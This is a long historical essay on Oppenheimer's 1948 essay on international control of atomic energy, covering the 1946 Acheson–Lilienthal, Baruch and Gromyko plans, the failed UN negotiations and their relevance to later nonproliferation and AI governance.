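# Oppenheimer's 1948 essay "International Control of Atomic Energy" and its use as a precedent for AI governance

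## The 1946 plans for international control and the United Nations talks

In January 1948 the American physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer published the essay "International Control of Atomic Energy" in the journal *Foreign Affairs*. In the 1940s, "international control" meant placing atomic weapons, and the materials and plants used to make them, under an international body. The United States had proposed such a plan at the United Nations in June 1946, and the Soviet Union had opposed it. Oppenheimer wrote to explain the plan and to ask why the talks had failed. People who want international institutions for artificial intelligence now cite the episode as a precedent, though most of them appear to have the 1946 plans in mind rather than the essay.

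Oppenheimer had directed the Los Alamos laboratory, which designed the first atomic bombs. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) and *The Manhattan Project*, an online history, both name him as the primary author of the report behind the plan. In 1948 he was therefore writing about a plan that was largely his own but that someone else had amended.

### The Board of Consultants

The diplomatic commitment came before any plan. In November 1945 the United States, Britain and Canada jointly declared that there was no adequate defence against atomic weapons and that no nation could keep a monopoly on them. In late December the American, British and Soviet foreign ministers met in Moscow and proposed a United Nations commission on the subject. The General Assembly unanimously created it on 24 January 1946. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Vyshinsky, wholeheartedly supported the resolution,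 according to the contemporary newspaper report *U.N.O. and Atomic Energy*.

This UN Atomic Energy Commission was to propose ways to exchange basic science, keep atomic energy to peaceful uses, eliminate atomic weapons from national armaments, and protect states that complied against those that cheated, as quoted in *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946). The Assembly wanted the work to proceed in stages but did not settle whether the safeguards or the elimination of weapons should come first. The two sides spent the next two years on that question.

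Washington, meanwhile, needed something to propose. On 7 January Secretary of State James Byrnes had appointed a committee under Dean Acheson, his deputy, and on 23 January this committee appointed a Board of Consultants to do the detailed work. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power and development agency, chaired the Board. Oppenheimer was its only physicist. The other three members were company executives: Chester Barnard of New Jersey Bell Telephone, Charles Thomas of Monsanto and Harry Winne of General Electric. (Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study that draws lessons for AI, make Lilienthal a chairman of Acheson's committee and Oppenheimer the leader of the consultants. The title page of the consultants' report names Lilienthal as the Board's chairman.)

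The five men worked on almost nothing else for seven weeks. They had expected to list alternatives without recommending any, but they agreed on a single plan. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), dated 16 March 1946 and usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report, set out that plan. Byrnes released it as a basis for public discussion and made clear that it was not a statement of policy.

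### The Acheson–Lilienthal report

The Board first looked for a way to make inspection work, but concluded that no force of inspectors could provide security while nations ran the dangerous plants themselves. It instead proposed an international body, the Atomic Development Authority, that would do the dangerous work itself. This approach can be called joint development.

The Board had a starting point for control because atomic explosives require uranium. Uranium is the only substance found in nature in any abundance that can sustain a chain reaction. Thorium cannot sustain one alone, but it can also yield an atomic explosive when combined with a good deal of uranium at the start. Geologists advised the Board that both elements occur in high concentrations only under special conditions, which limited the area that anyone would have to watch.

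The Authority would own or lease the world's useful uranium and thorium. Barnard and colleagues wanted it to do all the mining, run the refineries, keep the stockpiles and even sell by-products such as vanadium and radium. It would also build and operate the reactors that make plutonium and the plants that separate uranium-235, the two bomb materials, and would eventually take over the American plants at Hanford and Oak Ridge. Only the Authority would be allowed to do research on atomic explosives.

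Dangerous activities were reserved for the Authority, while nations and private firms could carry out safe ones under licence. The Board counted an activity as dangerous if, as it stood or after subtle alteration, it solved one of the three main problems of making a bomb: finding the raw material, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235 of the right quality, and turning either into a weapon. Prospecting, mining, refining, enrichment, plutonium production and explosives research were therefore dangerous. Small research reactors and the use of radioactive tracers in medicine and science were safe. Power reactors of 100,000 to 1,000,000 kilowatts could also count as safe, more marginally, if they ran on "denatured" fuel, which is bomb material mixed with something that makes it unsuitable for bombs. The Authority would lease out this fuel and review the reactor designs. The Board estimated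 that a government that diverted the fuel from one such power reactor might need two or three years to make a small number of weapons from it.

Denaturing was the plan's weak point. Baruch told the United Nations three months later that the public had overestimated it, and Zaidi and Dafoe write that it is not technically possible. That is roughly right for plutonium but goes too far for uranium, because diluting uranium-235 with the more common uranium-238 does make it unusable in weapons until it is enriched again. The Board expected discoveries to shift its boundary between safe and dangerous activities, and gave the Authority the job of re-examining it.

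The Board's plan kept inspection, but in a smaller role. Because only the Authority could lawfully mine uranium, anyone else's mine would be a violation in itself, and nobody would have to prove what the ore was for. The Board foresaw systematic, large-scale inspection only for raw materials. The Authority's engineers would see the inside of licensed plants while advising on them. The Board suggested that if the Authority suspected a secret plant, it might present its evidence to the International Court, which could then ask the government concerned to grant access.

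The Board relied on the location of the Authority's plants and stockpiles rather than on a list of punishments. The Authority would spread them among nations, so that if a government seized those on its own soil, its rivals would have similar ones on theirs. The seizure would serve as a warning, and other nations would have time to act, alone or together.

As for what the United States would give up, and when, Acheson's committee sketched four steps for the release of information:

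1. During the UN talks, the delegates would receive what they needed to judge the proposals. The committee thought this might save a well-equipped rival as much as a year out of five.
2. Once the Authority existed, it would receive most of the remaining science, but no industrial know-how.
3. The know-how would follow when the Authority was ready to run plants.
4. The construction of the bomb would come last, when the Authority took up research on explosives.

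Physical control would pass in a similar order, from raw materials to production plants to explosives. The United States would have to stop making bombs at some stage, but neither the Board nor the committee set a date, and the committee left the timing to the American government. The Board pointed out that the United States would have atomic plants on its territory throughout the transition and would be well placed if the scheme collapsed halfway. It also acknowledged that, for the time being, other countries could either trust American good intentions or start secret programmes of their own.

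### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised Woodrow Wilson and Franklin Roosevelt, to present an American plan. Baruch presented it on 14 June 1946. He kept the Authority from the Board's scheme, along with its monopoly of dangerous work, its licences and its research on explosives. He also kept the Board's provision for inspection, although Summerscales lists mandatory inspection among Baruch's additions.

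Baruch's main addition was a demand that the treaty fix penalties in advance for five offences: illegal possession or use of a bomb, illegal possession or separation of bomb material, seizure of the Authority's property, wilful interference with its work, and dangerous projects without a licence. He left the nations to decide what the penalties would be, but wanted punishment to be immediate and certain.

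Under the UN Charter, the Security Council could punish a state only if all five great powers (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) concurred, so any of the five could veto its own punishment. Baruch told the Commission, "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements." He argued that a state that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, leaving little time for debate. He wanted to remove the veto only for atomic violations.

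Baruch also settled the question that Acheson's committee had left open. The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of its existing ones as the treaty directed and give the Authority full know-how, but only after the nations had agreed on an adequate system of control, put it into operation and set up punishments for violations.

Baruch was looser than the Board on ownership. He spoke of bringing uranium and thorium under the Authority's "dominion", in a form that would depend on the geology and economics of each deposit, and of "managerial control or ownership" of dangerous activities. Zaidi and Dafoe take this as a shift of mining and refining to private industry, which the speech allows for but does not propose. They also count an early survey of Soviet raw materials among his changes, since the Soviet Union would have had to reveal secrets before the United States gave up much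 in return. But the Board had also made raw materials the Authority's first job, so that sequence did not originate with Baruch.

### The Gromyko Plan

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied with a plan that began with a ban. Under the *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (Gromyko, 1946), states would promise never to use, make or store atomic weapons, and would destroy all their stocks, finished or unfinished, within three months of the convention's entry into force. Any breach would be a most serious crime against humanity, and each state would have six months to pass laws with severe penalties for violators. Gromyko later read these terms into the record of the UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-First Meeting* (1948).

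Only the United States had atomic bombs, so only it would have had any to destroy. Two committees under the Security Council would oversee control, one organising the exchange of information and the other seeing that states kept the agreement, and the veto would remain. According to the newspaper report *Atomic Energy Control*, when other delegates pressed Gromyko in July to explain how this would work, he answered that the Security Council could impose sanctions if necessary and that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection. *Soviet's Proposal* (1946), an article in New Zealand's Otago Daily Times, expressed little confidence that prohibition alone would achieve much.

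| | Acheson–Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Authority owns or leases all uranium and thorium, does the mining, owns and runs dangerous plants | Authority has "dominion" over ores, in varying forms; owns or manages dangerous plants and owns their product | No international ownership |
| Inspection | Large-scale for raw materials only; otherwise part of licensing and technical advice | Much the same, with assured access for the Authority's staff | No inspection system in the draft convention; a committee under the Security Council oversees compliance |
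| Sanctions | No fixed penalties; other nations act on the warning | Fixed penalties for five offences | National criminal laws; Security Council action if necessary |
| Veto | Not addressed | No veto over punishment for atomic violations | Veto stays |
| Order of steps | Raw materials first, then plants, then explosives; no date for the end of US bomb-making | Working control and punishments first, then the end of US bomb-making | Ban first, destruction of stocks within three months |

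### The vote of December 1946 and the year that followed

On 13 November the Commission resolved to report to the Security Council by the end of the year. Baruch submitted his proposed text on 5 December, and Gromyko forwarded it to Moscow in *Telegram, Gromyko to Cde. Dekanozov* (1946). From 17 December Gromyko took no part in the debate, saying he needed more time to study the proposals.

The Commission voted on its report on 30 December 1946. In a cable home the same day, the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), reported ten votes in favour, none against, and abstentions by the Soviet Union and Poland. Kihss (1946), in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, lists the ten as the United States, Britain, France, China, Australia, Brazil, Canada, Egypt, Mexico and the Netherlands. The abstentions did not block the report, which then went to the Security Council, where the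 Soviet Union had a veto. Zaidi and Dafoe mistakenly place the December vote in the Security Council and treat the abstentions as an effective veto.

In its *First Report of the Atomic Energy Commission to the Security Council* (1946), the Commission accepted that uranium and thorium had a unique place in any system of control. It called for one comprehensive treaty that would include the ban on weapons. An international agency would itself manage the crucial plants, and no veto would protect a wilful violator.

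Kihss described the veto over punishment as the only major point of difference. The gap on the veto had narrowed, since Gromyko now agreed that the control bodies could make day-to-day decisions by majority vote. But the Australian cable records three Soviet objections that day: that the report did not place control within the Security Council system, that its veto clauses amounted to a revision of the Charter, and that a decision to prohibit atomic weapons should have been the first step. The third objection was unrelated to the veto and repeated the Soviet position from June.

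Gromyko again called for a convention banning atomic weapons on 14 February 1947, at the UN Security Council's *Hundred and Sixth Meeting* (1947). He said that work on a control system could and should continue, but that it would inevitably take time and the convention should not wait for it. Eight months, he said, had already been wasted. On 11 June the Soviet government added its own proposals on control, which provided for international inspection but left the plants in national hands. The United States led the opposition to them. The Commission completed a second report in September. That autumn the Soviet delegation complained to the General Assembly, in the speech printed as *Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*, that eighteen months of work had not fulfilled any of the Commission's tasks.

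When Oppenheimer's essay appeared in January 1948, the UN Atomic Energy Commission still existed and had issued two reports, but there was no treaty. Five months later, the Security Council had a third report before it, and Gromyko was still basing his arguments on his draft convention of June 1946.

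## What Oppenheimer thought control required

In *International Control of Atomic Energy*, Oppenheimer (1948) set down what he and others who knew about the bomb had believed in the summer of 1945, when they hoped that nations might control it together. He wrote that "we are beyond advocacy, and not yet far enough for history," and he did not intend the essay to win support for the American plan.

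### The argument of the essay

He never laid the case out as a list, but parts II and III of the essay come down to five premises:

1. Atomic power and atomic weapons share most of their technology. Anyone who develops power also develops most of what it takes to make weapons.
2. Peaceful use needs openness. Neither power nor the new research tools could prosper fully unless people could speak candidly about the technical facts, which military secrecy forbids.
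3. Control needs joint work. Nations could control atomic weapons only if people of many nationalities worked together on atomic energy, in institutions that stood above any one nation.
4. Atomic energy was a good field in which to try this. Its science was international by tradition, nations had not yet built their own systems of control around it, and joint development made sense on technical grounds alone.
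5. Joint work on atomic energy could be a model for wider relations between states. The aim was to end war, and the bomb mattered because it showed that "war itself was obsolete".

Oppenheimer's case depends mostly on the claim that control requires joint work, but the essay does little to support it. Because nuclear power and nuclear weapons share technology, a country with a power programme is already most of the way to a bomb. This explains why a promise not to build one gives little assurance by itself, but not why inspectors could not check that promise. The argument that they could not is in the 1946 report.

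Atomic cooperation could hardly serve as a model for other fields if, as Oppenheimer thought, it was unlikely to succeed without comparable cooperation in them. At best, the two would have to develop together. Still, the hope behind the idea was real. In *Atomic Weapons and American Policy*, Oppenheimer (1953) recalled an early impression that the bomb might mark the end of wars like the Second World War.

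Oppenheimer had made the case for openness more fully in April 1947, before a committee of the UN Atomic Energy Commission. Research advances, he said in *Functions of the International Agency in Research and Development* (Oppenheimer, 1947), because people read about a problem, get excited and ask to work on it. They therefore need the information before anyone can tell whether they will make good use of it. Under national programmes, governments would keep the same secrets from one another, and peaceful work would slow down enormously. He even said that under an international agency, keeping knowledge of atomic explosives secret would be more dangerous than sharing it. He wanted the agency to have a monopoly in only two fields of research, atomic explosives and reactors that used large amounts of potential bomb material, and possibly in a third, radioactive poisons. Even in those fields,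 he would have banned only work that required significant quantities of nuclear fuel, because a competent agency would know where the fuel was but could not stop general staffs from thinking about targets.

National programmes hindered openness less than Oppenheimer expected. At a United Nations conference in Geneva in 1955, governments released a lot of reactor science while keeping their weapons work secret, and nuclear power then spread under national ownership. The need for openness is therefore a weaker argument for joint development than it seemed in 1948.

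### Why the Board preferred joint development to inspection

The Board of Consultants started with inspection in 1946 but gave it up. Barnard and colleagues thought that every stage from the mine to the weapon needed some control, and that inspectors would have to know as much about the work as the operators did. That is difficult in a young field. Inspectors can't search effectively for a factory that works on a principle they don't know, and operators who mean to cheat will keep their discoveries secret. The Board concluded that the controlling body had to do its own research and development or it would soon fall behind.

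The Board also doubted that good people would work for an agency that only policed. It expected such an agency to attract the sort of man who had once joined prohibition squads, whereas one that built reactors could recruit as the airlines did, by offering a place in a growing field.

The Board's main worry was national rivalry. As long as nations ran dangerous plants, each would suspect the others of preparing to convert them to weapons production, and that suspicion would be a reason to start a secret programme. Inspections could make matters worse, because inspectors would constantly be questioning the host nation's good faith. The Board thought Americans would find this as obnoxious as anyone else would.

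Two months later, Oppenheimer (1946) added his own argument in *Atomic Explosives*, an article in a chemistry and engineering magazine. He said the overlap between peaceful and military technology was a help to control, although most people saw it as a great obstacle. Even if nations renounced all uranium mining, he doubted that any agency would have the skill or endurance for the "dreary, sterile, and repressive job" of policing the ban. An international body needed useful work that its staff could take pride in, and the peaceful uses of atomic energy supplied it.

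### One enrichment plant under the two systems

A gaseous diffusion plant separates uranium-235 from uranium-238 by pumping uranium gas through porous barriers. Suppose a nation runs one and promises to use the output only for power. The plant is legal, so inspectors have to detect a change of purpose, such as diverted uranium-235, equipment that enriches further than declared, or skilled staff who have quietly moved to a second plant. The Board cited an estimate of 300 inspectors for one such plant. They would have to check individuals as well as accounts and instruments, and keep track of where scientists, and probably students, worked.

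Even then the warning would be hard to interpret. If the plant handles 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235 a year and its instruments are accurate to half a per cent, 25 kilograms could be missing without exceeding the margin of error. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear plants today, counts roughly that amount as enough for one bomb. A shortfall might mean theft or bad measurement, and the host would naturally blame the measurement.

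If the Authority runs the same plant, it hires the staff, keeps the books, and can choose from the start a process and layout that make diversion easier to spot. The instruments are no better, so the same 25 kilograms could still go missing. The hope was that the operators would have no government telling them to hide the loss, though some of them would be citizens of the host country. A second enrichment plant outside the Authority's control would be a violation in itself, as would a private uranium mine or any attempt to shut the Authority out of the first plant. The Board called this kind of signal a "red light".

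The Board somewhat overstated the advantage. A treaty that leaves plants under national control can also require governments to declare them all, which makes an undeclared plant just as clear a violation. Inspectors have to find it under either system. The Board admitted that its own plan carried some risk of illicit work, but it relied on the whole effort, from mine to bomb, being too large to hide. The Authority does end the doubt about declared plants, and it removes the legal national industry from which a secret programme could draw staff and equipment.

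### The limited appeal of atomic power

Joint development required atomic energy to have peaceful uses worth developing. In the essay Oppenheimer wrote that the form of any protection against atomic war would depend heavily on the answer to "Is there any good in the atom?" He answered yes, but admitted that this sounded weak beside the bomb. He knew of only two kinds of peaceful use. The first was radioactive tracers and radiation, which would gradually help science and medicine. The second was power, which would take many years, perhaps decades, and nobody could yet say what it would cost.

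In his 1947 testimony, Oppenheimer gave rough dates for the development of atomic power. He expected a demonstration of atomic electricity within five years and special uses, where cost did not matter, within ten to twenty. He thought atomic energy would take thirty to fifty years to add substantially to the world's power. That was a good forecast, since nuclear plants became a large source of electricity in the 1970s and 1980s.

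The American plan for international control was also a poor offer in 1946. The United States asked governments to give up their uranium, admit foreign engineers and renounce the option of a bomb. In return they would get some protection from atomic war, and electricity a generation later. Much of Europe and Asia was short of food and fuel. Oppenheimer wrote that an appeal to such peoples based on atomic power "could hardly be made in honesty". Only professional scientists were keen, and he conceded that the planners had perhaps not seen how much this would dampen the interest of other governments, whose support they needed.

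The Board had relied on the benefits partly to attract able staff to the Authority. Distant prospects were enough for that, because engineers like a young field, but governments needed a more immediate reason. Barnard and colleagues had written that only safeguards built around these hopeful prospects could succeed. If the prospects were as remote as Oppenheimer thought in 1948, this dependence on them was a serious weakness in the plan.

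### Partial measures and the later nuclear treaties

In part V of the essay, Oppenheimer asked whether a more modest scheme might be enough, one that banned atomic weapons and included some inspection but left dangerous plants in national hands. The Soviet proposals of June 1947 were partial measures of this kind. Oppenheimer saw little encouragement in the history of attempts to outlaw weapons. He also thought that Soviet secrecy and police control ruled out the openness any such scheme would need, though he conceded that less radical steps might have been enough with a different rival. As things stood, he expected partial measures to bring neither immediate security nor later cooperation.

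Governments later tried to control atomic energy through treaties and inspection. In 1957 they founded the IAEA, which promotes peaceful nuclear technology and inspects it. In 1968 they opened the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) for signature. Under it, five states kept their atomic weapons and promised to negotiate on disarmament, while the other members renounced such weapons and accepted IAEA inspection of their nuclear material. Members still run their own reactors and enrichment plants, an arrangement the Board had considered hopeless.

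The Non-Proliferation Treaty has worked much better than the Board's verdict suggested. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s. Nine have it today, and nobody has used one in war since 1945. The treaty does not deserve all the credit, since many countries had a nuclear-armed ally to protect them and others never wanted their own weapons. Still, most countries with power reactors have no bomb.

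The Board's worries fit Iran much better. Iran belongs to the NPT, which does not forbid its members to enrich uranium, even to a high level, if they declare the work and admit inspectors. According to the Associated Press report *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026), the IAEA puts Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, a short step from weapons grade, at 440.9 kilograms. Measuring the stock could not establish what Iran intended to use it for. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and Iran has kept inspectors out of those sites since. In November 2026 it told the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not proceed while Iran was under threat of attack.

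The agency would normally check such material every month. It now cannot say what has happened to the material, and it does not know exactly where at Isfahan to find an enrichment plant that Iran disclosed shortly before the strikes. Its only inspections in the last quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power station, as Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*.

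Enforcement has stalled as well. On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia and China voted against and can veto Council action, so the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) considers action unlikely. A similar report in 2006 did lead to sanctions. The NPT's review conference had already deadlocked over Iran in May, according to Goodman's *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (2026).

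Under the Authority, the warning would at least have come much earlier, because any Iranian enrichment plant would have been a violation from the day construction began. But other states would still have had to agree on a response, and a great power could still have blocked action in the Security Council unless the veto had been removed for such violations, as Baruch wanted.

In Oppenheimer's defence, he was judging the near future. He wrote that none of the alternatives had "any elements of hopefulness in the short term", and the NPT came twenty years later, when five states had the bomb. The NPT's drafters also had a different goal, which was to stop the bomb from spreading to more countries. Oppenheimer wanted to change relations between the United States and the Soviet Union so that war between them became unlikely. Both countries went on to build tens of thousands of weapons, and no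 partial measure prevented it.

That defence covers only part of what Oppenheimer wrote. He also said that more modest attempts at control were likely to aggravate international rivalry, and he didn't limit that claim to any period. Yet American and Soviet diplomats drafted the NPT together, so the two rivals were cooperating on atomic weapons through a partial measure.

### World government

Oppenheimer's larger goal brought him close to the advocates of world government, a popular cause in the United States in the 1940s. He was guarded about this in the essay, writing that the patterns set by atomic control, if nations extended them, would supply vital elements of a new international law and were "not unrelated to the ideals" of those advocates.

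Oppenheimer had been much bolder in 1946. In *Atomic Explosives* he agreed that there could be no permanent peace without world government. He wrote that the consultants' plan would set up such a government "in the field of atomic energy", with international law, no legal veto and a partial renunciation of national sovereignty. The article appeared three weeks before Baruch's speech against the veto. Common Dreams, an American news site, quotes nearly the same passage from an article he wrote for the *New York Times Magazine* that June. It also quotes a longer piece from the same year in which he treated preventing atomic war and eliminating war as the same problem.

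The audience may partly explain the difference in tone. According to the Global Governance Forum, the 1948 essay began as a speech to military and foreign service officers in September 1947, while the magazine article came from a speech in Pittsburgh in May 1946. The negotiations had also gone badly between the two speeches.

Oppenheimer wanted to begin with international control of one field and hoped that nations would repeat the step in others. Even in 1946, he found it hard to agree with people who thought that a world government with general powers was directly possible. Common Dreams calls him one of the leading proponents of world government, which is too strong if it means a government of that kind. He also left any state free to refuse to ratify the Authority's charter or to withdraw later, though he thought that either would mean the end of the Authority. The NPT has proved more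 durable in that respect, since the other members carried on after North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

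## Oppenheimer's explanation of the failure, tested against the historical record

Oppenheimer opened the essay with a story in which Confucius meets a woman weeping in a forest because a tiger has eaten her son. The same tiger ate her husband a year earlier, and her father the year before that. Confucius asks why she doesn't leave, and she answers that "the government is so excellent." Oppenheimer wrote that the story often came to mind when he watched American efforts to turn atomic energy to good ends and the frustrations of the UN talks.

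In the old Chinese version, translated in the Chinese Text Project's *Tan Gong II*, the woman stays because the place has no oppressive government, and Confucius tells his disciples that oppressive government is more terrible than tigers. She chooses the lesser of two evils, whereas Oppenheimer's woman just admires a government that does nothing about the tiger. Oppenheimer didn't explain the story, but he probably meant that Americans were taking comfort in the quality of their plan while the danger remained. He came close to making this point in *The Open Mind*, a speech from December 1948, where he said that "the excellence of our proposals" had not quite quieted "the uneasy conscience" (Oppenheimer, 1949).

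So why had a good plan failed? Oppenheimer gave five causes, scattered through the essay.

### Soviet non-cooperation

Oppenheimer called Soviet non-cooperation "a most essential part of a true answer" but declined to analyse it, because he was writing about American intentions. By his account, most of the planners in 1945 thought cooperation would reverse past Soviet policy. They did not believe the Soviet leaders already leaned towards openness, but they hoped that atomic energy would bring the reversal about. By the end of the essay, he had made this reversal, which the plan was supposed to produce, a condition of the plan's success.

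The Soviet record mostly supports Oppenheimer's explanation. In *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, published by the Wilson Center, the historian David Holloway examines cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan. He also wanted to deny the United States any political gain from its monopoly, so it made sense to attack the plan and offer a coherent alternative. Holloway warns that the care Stalin and Molotov took over their position does not mean they wanted an agreement, or even thought one possible.

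The Soviets did make one notable concession. On 7 November 1946 Molotov reported that the Americans were attacking the Soviet position because it lacked any provision for international control. He proposed adding permanent control with special inspection bodies, and Stalin approved this two days later. Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, had warned in October that the delegation seemed to oppose verification altogether. The concession looks like an attempt to strengthen a weak debating position. It also placed the inspectors within the Security Council system, where Moscow had a veto.

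The Soviet refusal was less a matter of plain obstinacy than "non-cooperation" suggests, because the Soviet Union had reasonable objections to this particular plan. Zaidi and Dafoe list what it stood to lose. Inspectors would have located its mines and plants, which would have helped anyone who wanted to bomb them, at a time when several American generals and columnists were arguing for preventive war. The United States and its allies dominated the UN, and Skobel'tsyn expected any control body to be American in practice. The newspaper *Pravda* asked why the United States could go on making bombs through most of the transition.

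Stalin might have rejected even a better plan. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. He added that Stalin understood that Truman would not give up American ones. Gromyko was an interested party recalling events long afterward, but he had conducted the talks for the Soviet Union, and his account fits Stalin's decision in August 1945 to begin a full-scale bomb program.

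### No early approach to the Soviet leaders

Oppenheimer wrote that there were already two reasons for doubt in 1945. Soviet policy might have hardened into almost total non-cooperation, and the Soviet leaders might distrust allies who had built the bomb without them. Both were reasons for talks between heads of state. Instead, the Americans had been working out their own policy and had not approached the Soviet leaders "early enough, on a high enough plane".

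The Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill in May 1944 and Roosevelt that August to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and start negotiating. Bohr thought he had made an impression on Roosevelt, but he had mainly made Roosevelt wonder whether he was a security risk. In July 1945 Oppenheimer himself advised the government's committee on the bomb to inform the Soviets, and the committee agreed unanimously (Borghi 2019, *Political Authority or Atomic Celebrity*). But at the Potsdam conference on 24 July, Truman only mentioned casually to Stalin that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force, which outraged Oppenheimer. His complaint in 1948 was therefore partly about advice he had given and Truman had not followed.

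Oppenheimer was right that the talks were held at too low a level. Stalin largely ran Soviet atomic diplomacy himself and left his diplomats little freedom, so talks with Gromyko could not replace talks with Stalin. It is less clear that a franker conversation at Potsdam would have changed much. Soviet spies had already penetrated the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, so Stalin would have learned more about American intentions than about the bomb. Frankness might have earned some goodwill, but Stalin sped up his own programme after Hiroshima, and a warning two weeks earlier is unlikely to have stopped him.

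### The move to the United Nations

Oppenheimer thought that handing the subject to the UN had hurt the chances of a "genuine meeting of minds", because delegates there could touch on matters of the highest policy only "with difficulty and clumsily". The Soviet Union had a part in choosing this forum, since Stalin had agreed to the UN commission in December 1945.

The cables make this cause look weaker in one respect, because they show that the subject did reach the top. Stalin personally approved Soviet positions and insisted on specific wording. But he was approving language for a public contest, which supports Oppenheimer's explanation. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, by mid-1946 the American administration had lost whatever hope it had of an agreement and kept negotiating for propaganda purposes, while the Soviet side wanted propaganda and information about the American programme. The two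 governments moved slightly closer to private talks in November 1946, when the American ambassador in Moscow told a Soviet deputy foreign minister that Truman was interested in atomic control, and asked to see Stalin. By then the Commission had resolved to report before the end of the year.

The public setting also encouraged the quarrel over the veto. Oppenheimer's fellow consultant Chester Barnard said in a lecture at Dartmouth College, which the college's alumni magazine printed in February 1948 as *Atomic Energy Control*, that he and Lilienthal had "begged" Baruch not to raise the veto. Barnard had told Baruch that it would create a blind alley and let the Russians "dance up and down indefinitely". He also thought the issue was irrelevant, because if a nation broke the treaty, war would in effect have begun, and nobody would wait nine months for the Security Council to hold an inquiry.

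Zaidi and Dafoe agree that the veto had no strategic importance. But dropping the demand to waive it would not have produced a treaty, because the Soviets also rejected the proposed order of steps.

Oppenheimer mentioned neither Baruch nor the veto in the essay. He complained only that the American policy process had introduced "some irrelevant and some inconsistent elements". In *The Open Mind* he listed the removal of the veto among the essential elements of the American proposals, which is evidence against reading the complaint as a criticism of Baruch.

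### Atomic policy kept apart from foreign policy

The drawback Oppenheimer stressed "above all" was a "schizophrenic separation" between atomic policy and everything else. The United States asked the Soviet Union for confidence and cooperation on atomic energy while denying, in many other disputes, that either was possible.

The calendar of early 1946 shows what he meant. While the Board of Consultants was working on its plan, news of a Soviet spy ring broke, and the diplomat George Kennan sent his "Long Telegram" from Moscow, arguing that Soviet hostility ran deep. The Soviet Union missed a deadline to withdraw its troops from Iran, and Churchill gave his "Iron Curtain" speech. According to a review on the history website Not Even Past of a book by Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko, the espionage news made cooperation with Stalin political suicide for Truman. (Historians disagree about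 how much the spying changed American policy, as Zaidi and Dafoe note.)

Oppenheimer's diagnosis is convincing, but he offered no clear remedy. The United States could have brought the two policies together by being more accommodating over Germany, Poland and Iran, or by being tougher about the atom. He acknowledged that as relations worsened, Washington had attached guarded conditions to its atomic proposals to avoid a disadvantage during the transition. The two policies were therefore already converging in 1946, but because atomic policy was getting tougher, agreement became less likely.

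### The American wish to keep the monopoly

Oppenheimer wrote that the United States would give up its atomic advantages "only reluctantly". He thought Americans yearned for a trusteeship, in which other nations would recognise their peaceful intent and gladly let them remain the only owners of the bomb. They also wanted to keep what they knew from potential enemies. He called these desires natural and inevitable, but said they were in "bleak contradiction" to a plan that asked everyone to renounce sovereignty, secrecy and rivalry.

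Herken (1988) judges American motives more harshly in *The winning weapon*. He argues that American diplomats tried to make the bomb an absolute advantage in negotiations with the Soviet Union, and that this policy failed utterly in the Berlin crisis of 1948. Zaidi and Dafoe, who rely heavily on Herken, give three reasons why so many officials were lukewarm about international control or opposed it. With smaller forces after the war, the United States could not defend Europe against a Soviet invasion without the bomb. Officials also believed that the atomic monopoly gave them the power to coerce. Finally, they were not very worried about an arms race because they expected to win it.

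That confidence was badly misplaced, as the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949. In 1948, General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote that the Russians used axle grease where Americans used fine lubricating oils. One American war plan assumed that the monopoly would probably last until 1956, and some of Truman's advisers thought a Soviet bomb was a generation away, according to *The winning weapon*.

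Oppenheimer was rather lenient toward his own government. He attributed American caution largely to Soviet hostility, but some of that caution came earlier. Secretary of State Byrnes accepted a cooperative approach in late 1945 only after he found that the bomb was not helping him bargain with the Soviets. Baruch and his team supported control only if it required no substantial compromise from the United States.

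Oppenheimer had been harsher in private. He told Lilienthal, whose journal Borghi quotes, that Russia would refuse, that Americans would take the refusal as proof of warlike intentions, and that this would suit the people who wanted the country "on a war footing". The essay includes none of this forecast.

### Whether a deal was possible

Oppenheimer criticized American policy but doubted that better diplomacy would have worked. He wrote that events gave "little support to the view" that "prompter, clearer and more magnanimous action" would have achieved American purposes. He thought the question might be meaningless, and that only a historian with free access to Soviet decisions could begin to answer it. He believed the early hopes would have had substance only with a profound change in Soviet policy and "a corresponding reorientation of our own". He expected the Soviet change to come first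 and to alter American purposes in turn.

Zaidi and Dafoe reach a similar verdict with much more evidence. They call the failure "overdetermined", by which they mean that several obstacles stood in the way and that clearing up the muddle in policymaking would probably not have been enough. Two of the obstacles would have troubled even well-meaning governments:

- Control had to come in stages, and each stage favoured somebody. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, complained that Baruch's plan asked the Soviet Union to show its only two cards, its uranium and its scientific progress, before the United States decided whether to go on playing.
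- Inspection had to be thorough enough to rule out a secret bomb programme, but inspection that thorough would also have shown an enemy where to strike.

They caution that this is a single case, in which one large shock could have changed the outcome, and that historians have studied the Soviet side much less than the American.

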